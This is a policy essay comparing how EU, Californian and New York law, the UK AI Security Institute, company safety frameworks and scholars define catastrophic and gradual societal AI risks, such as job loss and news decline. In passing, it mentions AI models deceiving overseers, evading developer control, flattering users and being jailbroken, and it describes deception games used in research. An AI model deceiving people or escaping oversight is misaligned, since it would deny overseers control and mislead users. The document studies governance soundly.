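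So a harm can stay on the list even if it is difficult to measure, which it could not under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The FAA made a comparable allowance for emergency lighting, but it named the equipment and wrote the alternative rules itself. Under the Code, each company decides which additional risks are systemic, writes its own criteria for them and judges whether its model meets those criteria.

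Two provisions partly check this discretion. Signatories must describe their identification process in a report to the AI Office before they put a model on the market, so officials can see how a company arrived at a short list. The experts also included a precautionary principle, which they considered particularly important where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. But a company that leaves out economic disruption can argue in good faith that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, and that argument is hard to refute because the Act is vague.

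Published frameworks suggest that the mandatory list has had more influence than the open-ended process. The four main risks in OpenAI's document for regulators are the same as the Code's. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample company policy on the website of METR, which evaluates AI models, also uses these four as its primary categories and commits the company to identifying any additional ones. Companies may have assessed other risks in their reports to the AI Office, which are not necessarily public, but OpenAI's published policy does not yet have a fifth main category.

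### Numerical definitions in California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of "catastrophic risk" when they release a new model. The definition of that term therefore determines what they must assess.

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or more than $1 billion of property is damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

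- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident condition can matter more than the size of the harm. If a model contributed to one incident that killed 51 people, the incident would reach the threshold, but ten unconnected accidents that each killed 40 would not, despite causing 400 deaths in total. The condition makes the law easier to apply, since an investigator can examine one event and count its victims, but the law does not add up harms from separate incidents over time.

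California's law requires only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a looser test than the direct causation in Anthropic's 2023 policy. But it excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion works like a test of marginal risk, because a model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little to what a determined reader could already find.

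The law firm Goodwin reads the statute as focusing on catastrophe rather than on more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy (*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The statute's definition supports that reading. It covers weapons, crimes an AI commits without human supervision, and escapes from control, so misinformation counts only when it forms part of one of those.

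California's law requires regular review of some of its definitions, but not that of "catastrophic risk". From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. A frontier model is currently one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature could amend the definition of catastrophic risk at any time, but without regular review of that definition, the law is more likely to keep up with changes in which companies build powerful AI than with changes in how AI harms people.

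New York's legislators began with different thresholds. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that their bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as an event that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

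*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the amendments as bringing the Act into line with California's law. The Act's casualty figure is now 50 people. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", in the official text from the New York State Senate, opens with the same words as California's, "a foreseeable and material risk".

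The amendment halved the number of victims required, so the law now covers smaller disasters. As with the difference between OpenAI's two frameworks, the lower threshold did not add a new kind of harm. Because the two states' laws now align, companies can prepare one set of assessments for both. Regulators and courts also get a definition that two people might apply to the same event and reach the same answer, which the EU's phrase "society as a whole" does not yet offer.

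### Mass job loss under the two definitions

The difference is clearest for a harm that nobody intends. Suppose that over five years, employers in Europe and California replace office workers with software built on one company's frontier model. Two million people in each place lose their jobs, and many are still out of work a year later. The software works as advertised, and no one breaks the law.

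The hardest condition to meet in the EU definition is the link to high-impact capabilities. The job losses are specific to those capabilities if only the most advanced models can do the work reliably, but not if employers could have used a much older model. The company could also point out that employers made the decisions, and that some of these people might have lost their jobs anyway because of interest rates or a recession.

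The other conditions are easier to meet. Two million lost jobs would have a significant impact on the EU market, and the effect would spread along the value chain because many software companies build on the same model. The negative effects on society are foreseeable. The company might reply that cheaper services and new kinds of work will outweigh them, but Article 3 contains no rule for subtracting benefits from harms. The Code includes "economic security" among the examples that signatories must draw on when compiling their lists of risks, so a signatory would struggle to explain why it had never considered job losses.

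Mass job loss could therefore be a systemic risk in the EU, but not automatically. If the company decided that job loss was such a risk, it would have to write scenarios, estimate the harm, set criteria for an acceptable level of risk and hold back the model if the risk exceeded that level. If the company decided otherwise, it would have to describe to the AI Office how it had reached that view.

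California's statute much more clearly excludes the loss of two million jobs. At $50,000 each, the lost salaries come to $100 billion a year, a hundred times the statute's $1 billion threshold, but future wages are not obviously "property", even though the statute defines the word to include intangible property. The losses also come from thousands of separate decisions over five years, and the statute counts only damage from a single incident. Finally, the statute requires that the model help to build a weapon, commit a crime or escape control, and a model that processes invoices for an employer does none of these.

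That last condition would exclude job loss even if the others did not. Suppose that one company dismissed 100,000 people in one morning and gave their work to a model. Even if a court accepted that this was a single incident and that the workers had lost more than $1 billion in property, the dismissals would not count as a catastrophic risk, because the model would have done nothing on the statute's list of conduct. Removing the single-incident condition would therefore not be enough to bring unemployment under the law.

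Some widespread harms come close to meeting California's definition. If an AI agent with no meaningful human oversight defrauded a million people of $1,100 each, the losses would total $1.1 billion, and theft by false pretence is on the list. It would still be unclear whether a million frauds by one agent make up a single incident. A harm spread thinly over many victims might therefore count, provided it consists of something already recognised as a crime.

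### What public institutes study

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statutory definition of societal risk to apply. In *Our Research Agenda*, it says it chooses risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and that a government research body is well placed to address. It currently works on cyber misuse, dual-use science (research with both beneficial and dangerous uses), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

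Societal resilience covers risks that emerge as people and organisations use AI widely. AISI's examples include overreliance on AI, the mass spread of AI-generated content, market instability when many AI agents interact, and labour market changes that threaten economic stability. AISI thus explicitly studies job loss, which California's law excludes and EU law may or may not include.

AISI plans to track how businesses and individuals use AI through data collection, interviews, case studies and field observation, and then to inform policymakers about the risks. Unlike a pre-release safety test, this approach suits a harm that depends on how employers behave, since examining a model in a laboratory would not reveal it. But researchers can only observe widespread use after the developer has released the model.

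AISI's work on human influence is closer to conventional testing. It runs laboratory studies with human participants to measure how AI systems persuade or deceive them, and whether users form one-sided emotional bonds that leave them open to manipulation. In one design, a "detective" chats with another player, who has been told either to be honest or to deceive, and tries to work out that player's gender. An AI chatbot can play either part. AISI uses repeated rounds to measure how well an AI reads people's intentions and misleads them.

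AISI presents this game partly as research on loss of control, because escaping oversight might require an AI system to deceive its overseers. The experiment can therefore provide evidence about both a catastrophic risk and a societal one. AISI also plans to examine whether people who ask AI models for advice on their health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. Any harm would fall on individual users, but it could become a societal problem if hundreds of millions of people take such advice.

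The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI's agenda still covers societal questions and describes societal resilience as a new research activity for 2025. The agenda puts security first among its priorities, with an emphasis on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, crime and autonomous systems. Bias is not one of the six areas, although the UK's discussion paper for the 2023 summit had counted it among the societal harms.

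AISI's societal research also doesn't feed directly into decisions about whether to release a model. The institute says it has an effect mainly by informing officials, helping to develop international standards, and testing models as a technical partner of the companies, none of which involves approving or blocking a model. If AISI found strong evidence that a model was destabilising the labour market, it would have to persuade a government or a company to respond.

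In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written a risk management framework for organisations that develop or use AI. It covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) says that NIST organises the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and emphasises defining risks in the context where people will use the system. A hospital and a bank would therefore draw up different lists of risks. This approach is sensible for an organisation with a particular use in mind, but it is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, whose customers will use the model in contexts the developer cannot predict.

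The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, divides risks mainly by source and impact. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list its groups as malicious use, system malfunctions and systemic risks. EU law uses the last term differently. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, the report would class the attack as malicious use, while EU rules would class it under one of their four mandatory systemic risks. An EU official and a contributor to the report who both call for more work on systemic risk may therefore want different research.

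Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a study for the World Internet Conference, with a writing group based largely at Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The study does not represent any country's position. It identifies five areas of risk: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, "social cognition and structural risks", and catastrophic and existential risks. The second and fourth directly concern gradual damage to society. Information integrity covers the loss of public trust and of a shared basis for debate, and the fourth area covers imbalances that build up through long-term, widespread use of AI, for example in employment and education.

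The study's assessment of the evidence runs opposite to most company frameworks' priorities. According to the study, the first three areas, including information integrity, have already produced considerable real-world harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. One example in the study is a deepfake video that circulated before Ireland's 2025 presidential election and falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The video shows that such deceptions happen, but it is weaker evidence of lasting damage because the platform removed it after people reported it.

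The paper recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up slowly. It recommends testing before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance, for consequences that may be widespread and difficult to reverse. Loss of trust in news could belong in both groups, because it may take ten years to develop and much longer to repair.

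## The case for a short list drawn up by developers and technical experts

People who want a short list of risks argue that a safety framework is the wrong tool for most of the damage AI could do to elections, jobs or the news, though they do not usually deny that such damage could happen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out this view in detail. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

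### Four features of a suitable risk

The Forum considers frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features: the model adds marginal risk, the harm is severe and large in scale (for example, tens of billions of dollars in economic damage), there is a credible pathway to it, and the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. These features closely resemble OpenAI's criteria, except that the Forum does not require a risk to be measurable.

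The Forum's wording seems to allow a slow, irreversible harm. But the Forum adds that suitable risks typically give too little warning before the full harm arrives, whereas ten years of falling trust in the news would give plenty of warning.

The Forum sees consensus forming around weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. Every member's framework covers at least two of these risks. Many developers handle other risks through broader risk management policies, without the extra scrutiny the frameworks apply.

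One reason for this division is that it lets a company match its effort to the likelihood and size of each harm. Another is that governments generally recognise the dangers on the short list, while views of other AI risks may vary by culture. A company that sells one model in a hundred countries can assume that nearly every government objects to nerve gas attacks, but those governments may disagree about what counts as misinformation.

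The Forum also cites governments' definitions of catastrophe. The UK's National Risk Register sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The definition used by FEMA, the US disaster agency, supports the Forum's case less well. It includes extraordinary disruption that severely affects "national morale, and/or government functions", so FEMA includes harm to institutions in its most serious category without setting a numerical threshold for it.

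### Why the list should be short

Testing capacity is scarce. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how much work a single risk can take. Anthropic wanted to stop people from using jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Staff had to build filters into the company's products, keep the filters cheap and up to date, handle complaints about false alarms and rule on customers' requests for exemptions. They also had to make sure other companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same filters.

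Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like its policy, though he is unsure the result was worth all the effort. A company that tried to do the same for twenty harms would need far more staff or would have to give each harm less attention.

Proponents of a short list also argue that a vague category cannot trigger a decision. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes pairing each capability threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model did well, the company should assume it might be dangerous and act accordingly, because no harder practical test would remain. It is difficult to imagine a comparable task for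 "harm to society".

A risk can be precisely defined and still be hard to assess. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial and other work, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to leave a societal harm off the list. Defenders of a short list can reply that Anthropic at least knew which ability to test and which safeguards to activate.

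Speed matters too, because people can adapt to slower harms. In Karnofsky's example, criminals use a capable model to commit fraud, and the early cases lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI. This might greatly reduce the potential for fraud before the losses become too large. A pathogen that spreads from person to person may not allow time to learn in this way.

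Karnofsky therefore looks for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion, even after society takes countermeasures. In principle, he wants safeguards to prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products. Suppose that safeguards cost $1 billion and reduce the probability of a $1 trillion pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. They prevent $2 billion in expected damage, so they are worth the money:

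0.002 × $1,000 billion = $2 billion

If banks could limit the damage from a wave of fraud to $5 billion, safeguards costing $1 billion would have to reduce its probability by 20 percentage points to break even.

The last step in the argument is that existing laws and institutions can deal with slower harms, as the UK government argued before the Bletchley summit. In many countries, job applicants can already sue an employer whose software discriminates against them, and legislators can extend unemployment benefits as jobs disappear. But such laws work best when someone has broken a rule or officials can see who needs help. If cheap AI-written text gradually makes readers distrust all news, there may be nobody to sue. This step is the weakest because it assumes that institutions outside the company will act, with little evidence that they will.

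A short list can include some societal harms. In December 2024, Karnofsky proposed a list of six capabilities that included persuasion. His threshold is a dramatic fall in the cost of changing people's votes, views or actions, which researchers could test by comparing an AI campaign with traditional advertising in a randomised experiment. He admitted that the damage from a manipulated election was difficult to quantify but thought it might be large enough to justify inclusion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework four months later, so supporters of a short list can still disagree about what belongs on it.

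### Early frameworks and later revisions

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends frameworks that are vague or poorly justified at first. Like participants in the OECD workshop, he notes that AI developers face a very wide range of possible harms and lack past cases to study. He thinks AI risk management could take decades to mature.

Some people conclude that AI development should wait until then, and others that regulation should wait. Karnofsky finds both positions unappealing given how long the wait could be. He wants companies to treat a framework like a software product, releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. Google DeepMind, for example, called its 2024 framework "exploratory" and said it expected it to change significantly.

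This is also his answer to critics who find the frameworks less rigorous than those in older industries, as SaferAI later did. He argues that the likely alternative for now is to put off most risk management, since nobody can yet offer rigorous commitments. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list important open questions and eventually resolve them.

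Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) presents these commitments partly as prototypes for regulation. People who disagree about whether AI is close to being dangerous can still agree on what a company should do if a model passes a particular test. Governments find it harder than companies do to experiment with such rules, because every change to a law can start a new political fight. Karnofsky therefore suggests that laws could require broad practices, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies.

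Anthropic has revised its policy often, issuing nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. But the February 2026 rewrite dropped the company's pledge to pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he came to think binding commitments were harder to get right than he had believed. They can push staff to follow the letter of a rule at the expense of more useful safety work.

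Critics saw the changes as a broken promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the changes abandoned many previous commitments. Karnofsky replied that he always expected major changes, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies he helped design.

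His account explains why a company might need to revise its policy, but not how far outsiders can rely on the current version. A company can drop a rule because it was a mistake or because following it has become expensive, and the published change may look much the same in both cases. A company can also add societal harms to its list later, but there is little assurance that it will.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

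In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed moving much of the testing to a new body. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers under federal supervision. The AI industry would provide most of the money. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wants independent members to hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

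The body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

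The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and "other high-risk domains". For AI agents, testers could also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety rules. They would also check for good practices, such as watermarks on AI-generated images and reasoning that people can read. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months, and he wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

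The heads of rival companies agree with much of this list. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all pointed to dangerous cyber and bioweapon capabilities and wanted rules for a small class of frontier models. They differed mainly over who should have the final say.

Hassabis writes that other questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone" and that every part of society must help to answer them. These questions include what economic models would help everyone thrive, what values people want to live by, where they will find meaning, and how the human condition might change.

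This is a reasonable limit on the authority of technical experts, because a board of computer scientists has no special right to decide how quickly an economy should change. But Hassabis proposes an institution, a timetable and a possible power to delay release only for the technical questions. A model that could replace millions of office workers might pass every test he describes, and its developer could then release it while the rest of society was still discussing what to do about those workers' jobs.

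### The developers' conflict of interest

The people who make this case often have a stake in the result. A longer list means more tests and more possible reasons to delay a product. The Forum represents the companies that sell the models, and Hassabis runs one of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), he consulted virtually every major AI company before publishing his plan. Karnofsky disclosed in 2024 that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

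None of this makes their arguments wrong. It matters most where a company must judge for itself, for instance, how much danger its model adds. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add a small risk and the total becomes large. Suppose every developer allows its model to raise the yearly probability of a major cyberattack by up to one percentage point over the existing risk. Ten models that each raise it by half a point would all stay within the limit, but together they would add five points.

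Karnofsky gives some evidence of the problem from inside Anthropic, where he writes that risk assessment seemed to be under "distortive pressures" as the company prepared for its next level of safeguards. He saw no plausible way to meet the expected requirements in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so much that the effect would be similar. Anyone who judged that a model had crossed the threshold would have known how much the finding might harm the company.

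FINRA's record also gives reason for caution. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the regulator gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but did not use it on any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. A former FINRA enforcement chief has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply fully. These criticisms suggest that government supervision may not remove the effects of industry funding, though they do not show that an AI body would be equally lenient.

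Independent evaluators often have poor access, which weakens the argument that they would check the companies' work under developer-led testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra but received four and had to reduce the scope of its work. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

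Evaluators may also depend on the companies' goodwill. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, apart from free access to their models and computing power, but acknowledges that this access gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, wants independent audits and a clear plan for making Hassabis's voluntary system mandatory.

Mandatory audits with enough time would address much of the access problem, but they would not necessarily change the list of risks. SecureBio could have six months with a model and still learn nothing about its effect on employment, because SecureBio tests biology. Even a fully independent evaluator might check only the harms that a developer has chosen.

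### The value judgement in leaving a harm out

Even developers with no financial interest would have to make moral choices. Karnofsky's seemingly neutral $10 billion figure reflects one, because it weighs harms by their monetary cost. A $5 billion loss is about 0.02 per cent of annual output in the United States, but half of annual output in a country that produces $10 billion a year. Giving priority to sudden harms is also a moral choice. It may be sensible when later action can repair slow damage, but waiting hurts people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

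Supporters can point out that outside experts help choose the risks. The Frontier Model Forum describes surveys, workshops, forecasting studies and simulated crises in which specialists work out how a model might lead to disaster. Some developers also look for emerging risks by consulting experts in fields their current list doesn't cover. Consulting experts can correct factual mistakes, such as overestimating how easily a novice could obtain a pathogen. But knowing about pathogens does not help a biologist decide how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. The developers also choose which experts to invite, and a workshop that starts with weapons is unlikely to include many labour economists.

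Published reasoning makes these choices easier to challenge. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that companies had published thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them, and he set out his own criteria partly so that others could criticise them. Readers can now argue that he overestimates how quickly banks adapt to fraud, or that his damage figures ignore poor countries. However, the companies do not have to respond, and readers have no vote on what they test, even if their criticism is right.

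Karnofsky and the Forum both accept that expertise alone cannot answer this question. Karnofsky wants public input on which potential catastrophes justify costly safeguards. The Forum says that decisions about acceptable risks and benefits require inclusive public discussion and suitable governance. It does not specify a procedure for making those decisions, so for now its members continue to set the thresholds themselves.

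## The case for counting gradual and widespread harms

A list of sudden catastrophes leaves out many harms that people already suffer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names unlawful surveillance and intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent as two harms that get less emphasis in company frameworks. If people used AI to make fake nude pictures of 100,000 classmates and former partners, there would be about 2,000 times as many victims as California's figure of 50. But each picture would be a separate incident, and few victims would die or suffer what a court would call serious injury.

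Size thresholds can also count some of the harms a fault causes while excluding others. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), asks whether a model's having learned a slightly wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only once it causes billions of dollars in damage. A model that flatters its users, for example, might reinforce their prejudices or harm them psychologically long before then. Developers leave out such harms to keep their analysis focused, but they may learn of a fault later than they could have.

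### Maynard's orphan risks

Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and new technology at Arizona State University, uses the term "orphan risks" for dangers that fit badly into ordinary risk management, so organisations neglect them. The term comes from a programme for entrepreneurs that began in 2017. The university's *Why risk innovation is critical to the futures we aspire to* (2020) describes these risks as hard to quantify and easy to ignore, though they often cause trouble later. *Orphan risks* (2020), also from the university, defines a risk as a threat to something of value. For example, an app's founder might ask how changing attitudes to personal data could affect the business, which would mean considering privacy, public trust and users' loss of control over their own decisions.

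In July 2026 Maynard applied the idea to AI companies in a preprint, *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published since 2023. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. He found sudden, quantifiable risks in both kinds of document. Harmful manipulation appeared where the law required disclosure, but most of the frameworks companies designed for themselves left it out.

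Maynard's main example is OpenAI, which dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025 and included manipulation in its document for regulators a year later. He points out that California and the EU had by then begun to influence which risks companies named in public, and he sees little evidence that the danger itself had suddenly grown.

Maynard accepts that OpenAI's other measures against persuasion during that year were real. But the company had set no public threshold for persuasion, had not committed to any particular response, and kept no dated public record of how its thinking changed. A risk can therefore be an orphan in Maynard's sense while a company's staff are working on it.

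Maynard identifies four filters that a risk usually has to pass to stay in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. The first two resemble criteria OpenAI publishes. The last is harder to establish from documents, because a company is unlikely to write that it left out a risk to avoid falling behind a rival.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports part of this view. It scores policies on how well they cover different kinds of risk. OpenAI's framework gets 2.0 for security and conflict, while for economic and systemic risks Anthropic's gets 0.3 and Google DeepMind's gets 0.0. These scores depend heavily on the scorer's judgement. Google DeepMind is a partial exception to the pattern Maynard describes, because it added manipulation to its framework in 2025.

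A law can add a risk to a company's list without making the company do much about it, and a company's legal compliance framework is not always stricter than its safety policy. In criticisms that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its safety policy because the framework contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

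Maynard disclosed that Anthropic's AI model Fable 5 wrote an earlier version of the paper over two days, with his detailed feedback on several drafts. He then spent three days rewriting it without AI, and says that every part now reflects his own thinking. He also credits the model with some ideas he might not have reached himself. The model therefore contributed to an analysis of the company that made it, one of the four under study. Although readers can check the comparison against the companies' public documents, they cannot easily tell which interpretations began with the model.

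### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

Maynard is concerned with risks that nobody has publicly promised to manage. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further and argues that such harms could together cause the kind of disaster that short lists are meant to prevent. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) starts from what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the usual picture in which a superintelligent system causes human extinction or permanent decline through one abrupt event. The philosopher Toby Ord builds this picture into his definition of a catastrophe, which excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

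Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have become so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading systems have made markets unstable. Criminals have taken over large numbers of household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. The fragile markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided them so deeply that governments struggle to restore order. Countries busy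 with their own emergencies fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Some invented numbers show how testers could miss this. Say that a society can absorb a shock of size 100 and that the blackout is a shock of size 60. Five separate harms then each remove 10 per cent of whatever capacity is left:

100 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59

The society can no longer absorb a blackout it would once have survived easily. A tester who studied only one of the five harms would have found a remaining capacity of 90 and seen no cause for alarm. In Kasirzadeh's account, the harms also make one another worse, so the real loss could be greater.

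A defender of the short list could object that the cyberattack in the story, which blacks out three continents, would already count as catastrophic under most company frameworks, so developers should concentrate on preventing it. Kasirzadeh's best answer is that a sufficiently weak society might collapse after a much smaller shock, such as a storm or an ordinary banking crisis, which no AI developer could prevent.

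Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but weaker evidence for a collapse without recovery, since most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh claims only that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. She gives no probability for it and calls for computer simulations to develop it.

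Gradual damage can matter even if it never ends in collapse. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, takes up Kasirzadeh's idea, although the newsletter rejects the usual arguments about existential risk from AI. The essay gives the example of journalism, whose decline speeds up because chatbot users click through to news sources far less often than people who use traditional search engines. The wider effects may take a long time to appear. The essay argues that people get used to institutional decay because it is so common and slow, whereas they forget about pandemics because they are rare.

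### Harm depends on institutions and use

The damage from lost news traffic and the loss of trust in elections both depend on more than the model. On the sociotechnical view, harm comes from how a technology interacts with people, organisations and laws, so testers cannot find it by examining the technology alone.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes this case using the example of Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. After a levee failed, the authorities built a flood control system for $14.5 billion. But weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and a better levee doesn't fix those problems. Similarly, every developer might make its own model somewhat safer without much reducing the harm people suffer.

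The essay therefore recommends starting with a harm, tracing everything that contributes to it, and then deciding where to intervene. For fake sexual images, that might mean intervening at the websites that host the images as well as in the model that generates them. Developers typically work in the opposite direction, picking a dangerous capability and asking what harm it could lead to.

Speakers at the AI Impact Summit in India made similar arguments in February 2026. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) reports on a session co-hosted by the AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum. She said that technical tests matter but leave out a core question about what determines whether AI does good or harm once people use it. She argued that AI systems do harm because of the institutional, economic and political systems around them. Lourino Chemane, who leads work on Mozambique's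 national AI strategy, defined safety as the protection of people and "not only systems".

The speakers drew different conclusions. Yannis Ioannidis, the president of the Association for Computing Machinery, separated the safety of AI from the safety of its use. He saw no social issue in the technology itself and wanted to regulate its input data and its uses, but not its development. If he is right, a wide definition of risk belongs mostly in laws about how people use AI, and company safety frameworks can stay narrow. But a developer chooses the data and often sells the finished product too, so one company may be involved in both the technology and its use.

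### Can a wide definition guide a test?

Critics object that a category broad enough to include everything gives testers no guidance. This objection applies to Maynard's broad notion of risk. If a risk is a threat to anything of value, a cheap translation model is a risk to translators, who may lose their income, and withholding the model is a risk to readers who cannot afford a translator. The definition includes both risks but does not help anyone choose between them. Meta makes a related point about effort in a passage of its framework that Stelling and colleagues quote. The company says it concentrates on the most urgent catastrophes to avoid spreading its work across "a wide range of theoretical risks".

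One reply is that people can describe gradual harms precisely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out step-by-step pathways for six risks, including a gradual loss of control and environmental damage as well as weapons. AIGI (2025), a research group at Oxford, recommends systematic modelling in words where numbers are unavailable. Experts can also grade the severity of harms that have no price, as they did for harms to democratic norms and privacy in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

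Anyone who proposed a new risk could be required to say who would be harmed, through what steps, and what early sign to look for. For the decline of news, the sign might be a fall in the number of readers who click through from a chatbot to a newspaper. Proposals that could not meet this requirement would stay off the list.

This would give the category some limits, but a developer would still need to know how large a fall in clicks should delay a model's release. Kasirzadeh explicitly leaves the setting of critical thresholds to other work, so for now the wide definition is more useful for deciding what to monitor than for deciding when a company should stop.

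### What developers can control

A developer may also object that it doesn't control employers, newspapers or voters. The sociotechnical view strengthens this objection. If weak public services were partly to blame for the deaths after Katrina, the levee's engineers could not have prevented all of them. A company that held back its model to protect local newspapers might achieve little if a rival released a similar one the next month.

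Supporters of a wider definition reply that the work can be divided. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says organisations that deploy AI should assess particular uses, "not systemic risks". A hospital, for example, would examine how its own staff use a diagnostic tool but would not have to predict AI's effect on medicine as a whole. The essay also says outsiders with relevant expertise should help decide where to reduce risk.

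Companies in other industries have remained responsible despite having limited control. As the same essay notes, carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even when the sales contract forbids it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from the design and use of their services, and to take steps to reduce those risks. A platform can have this duty without being liable for everything that happens in an election.

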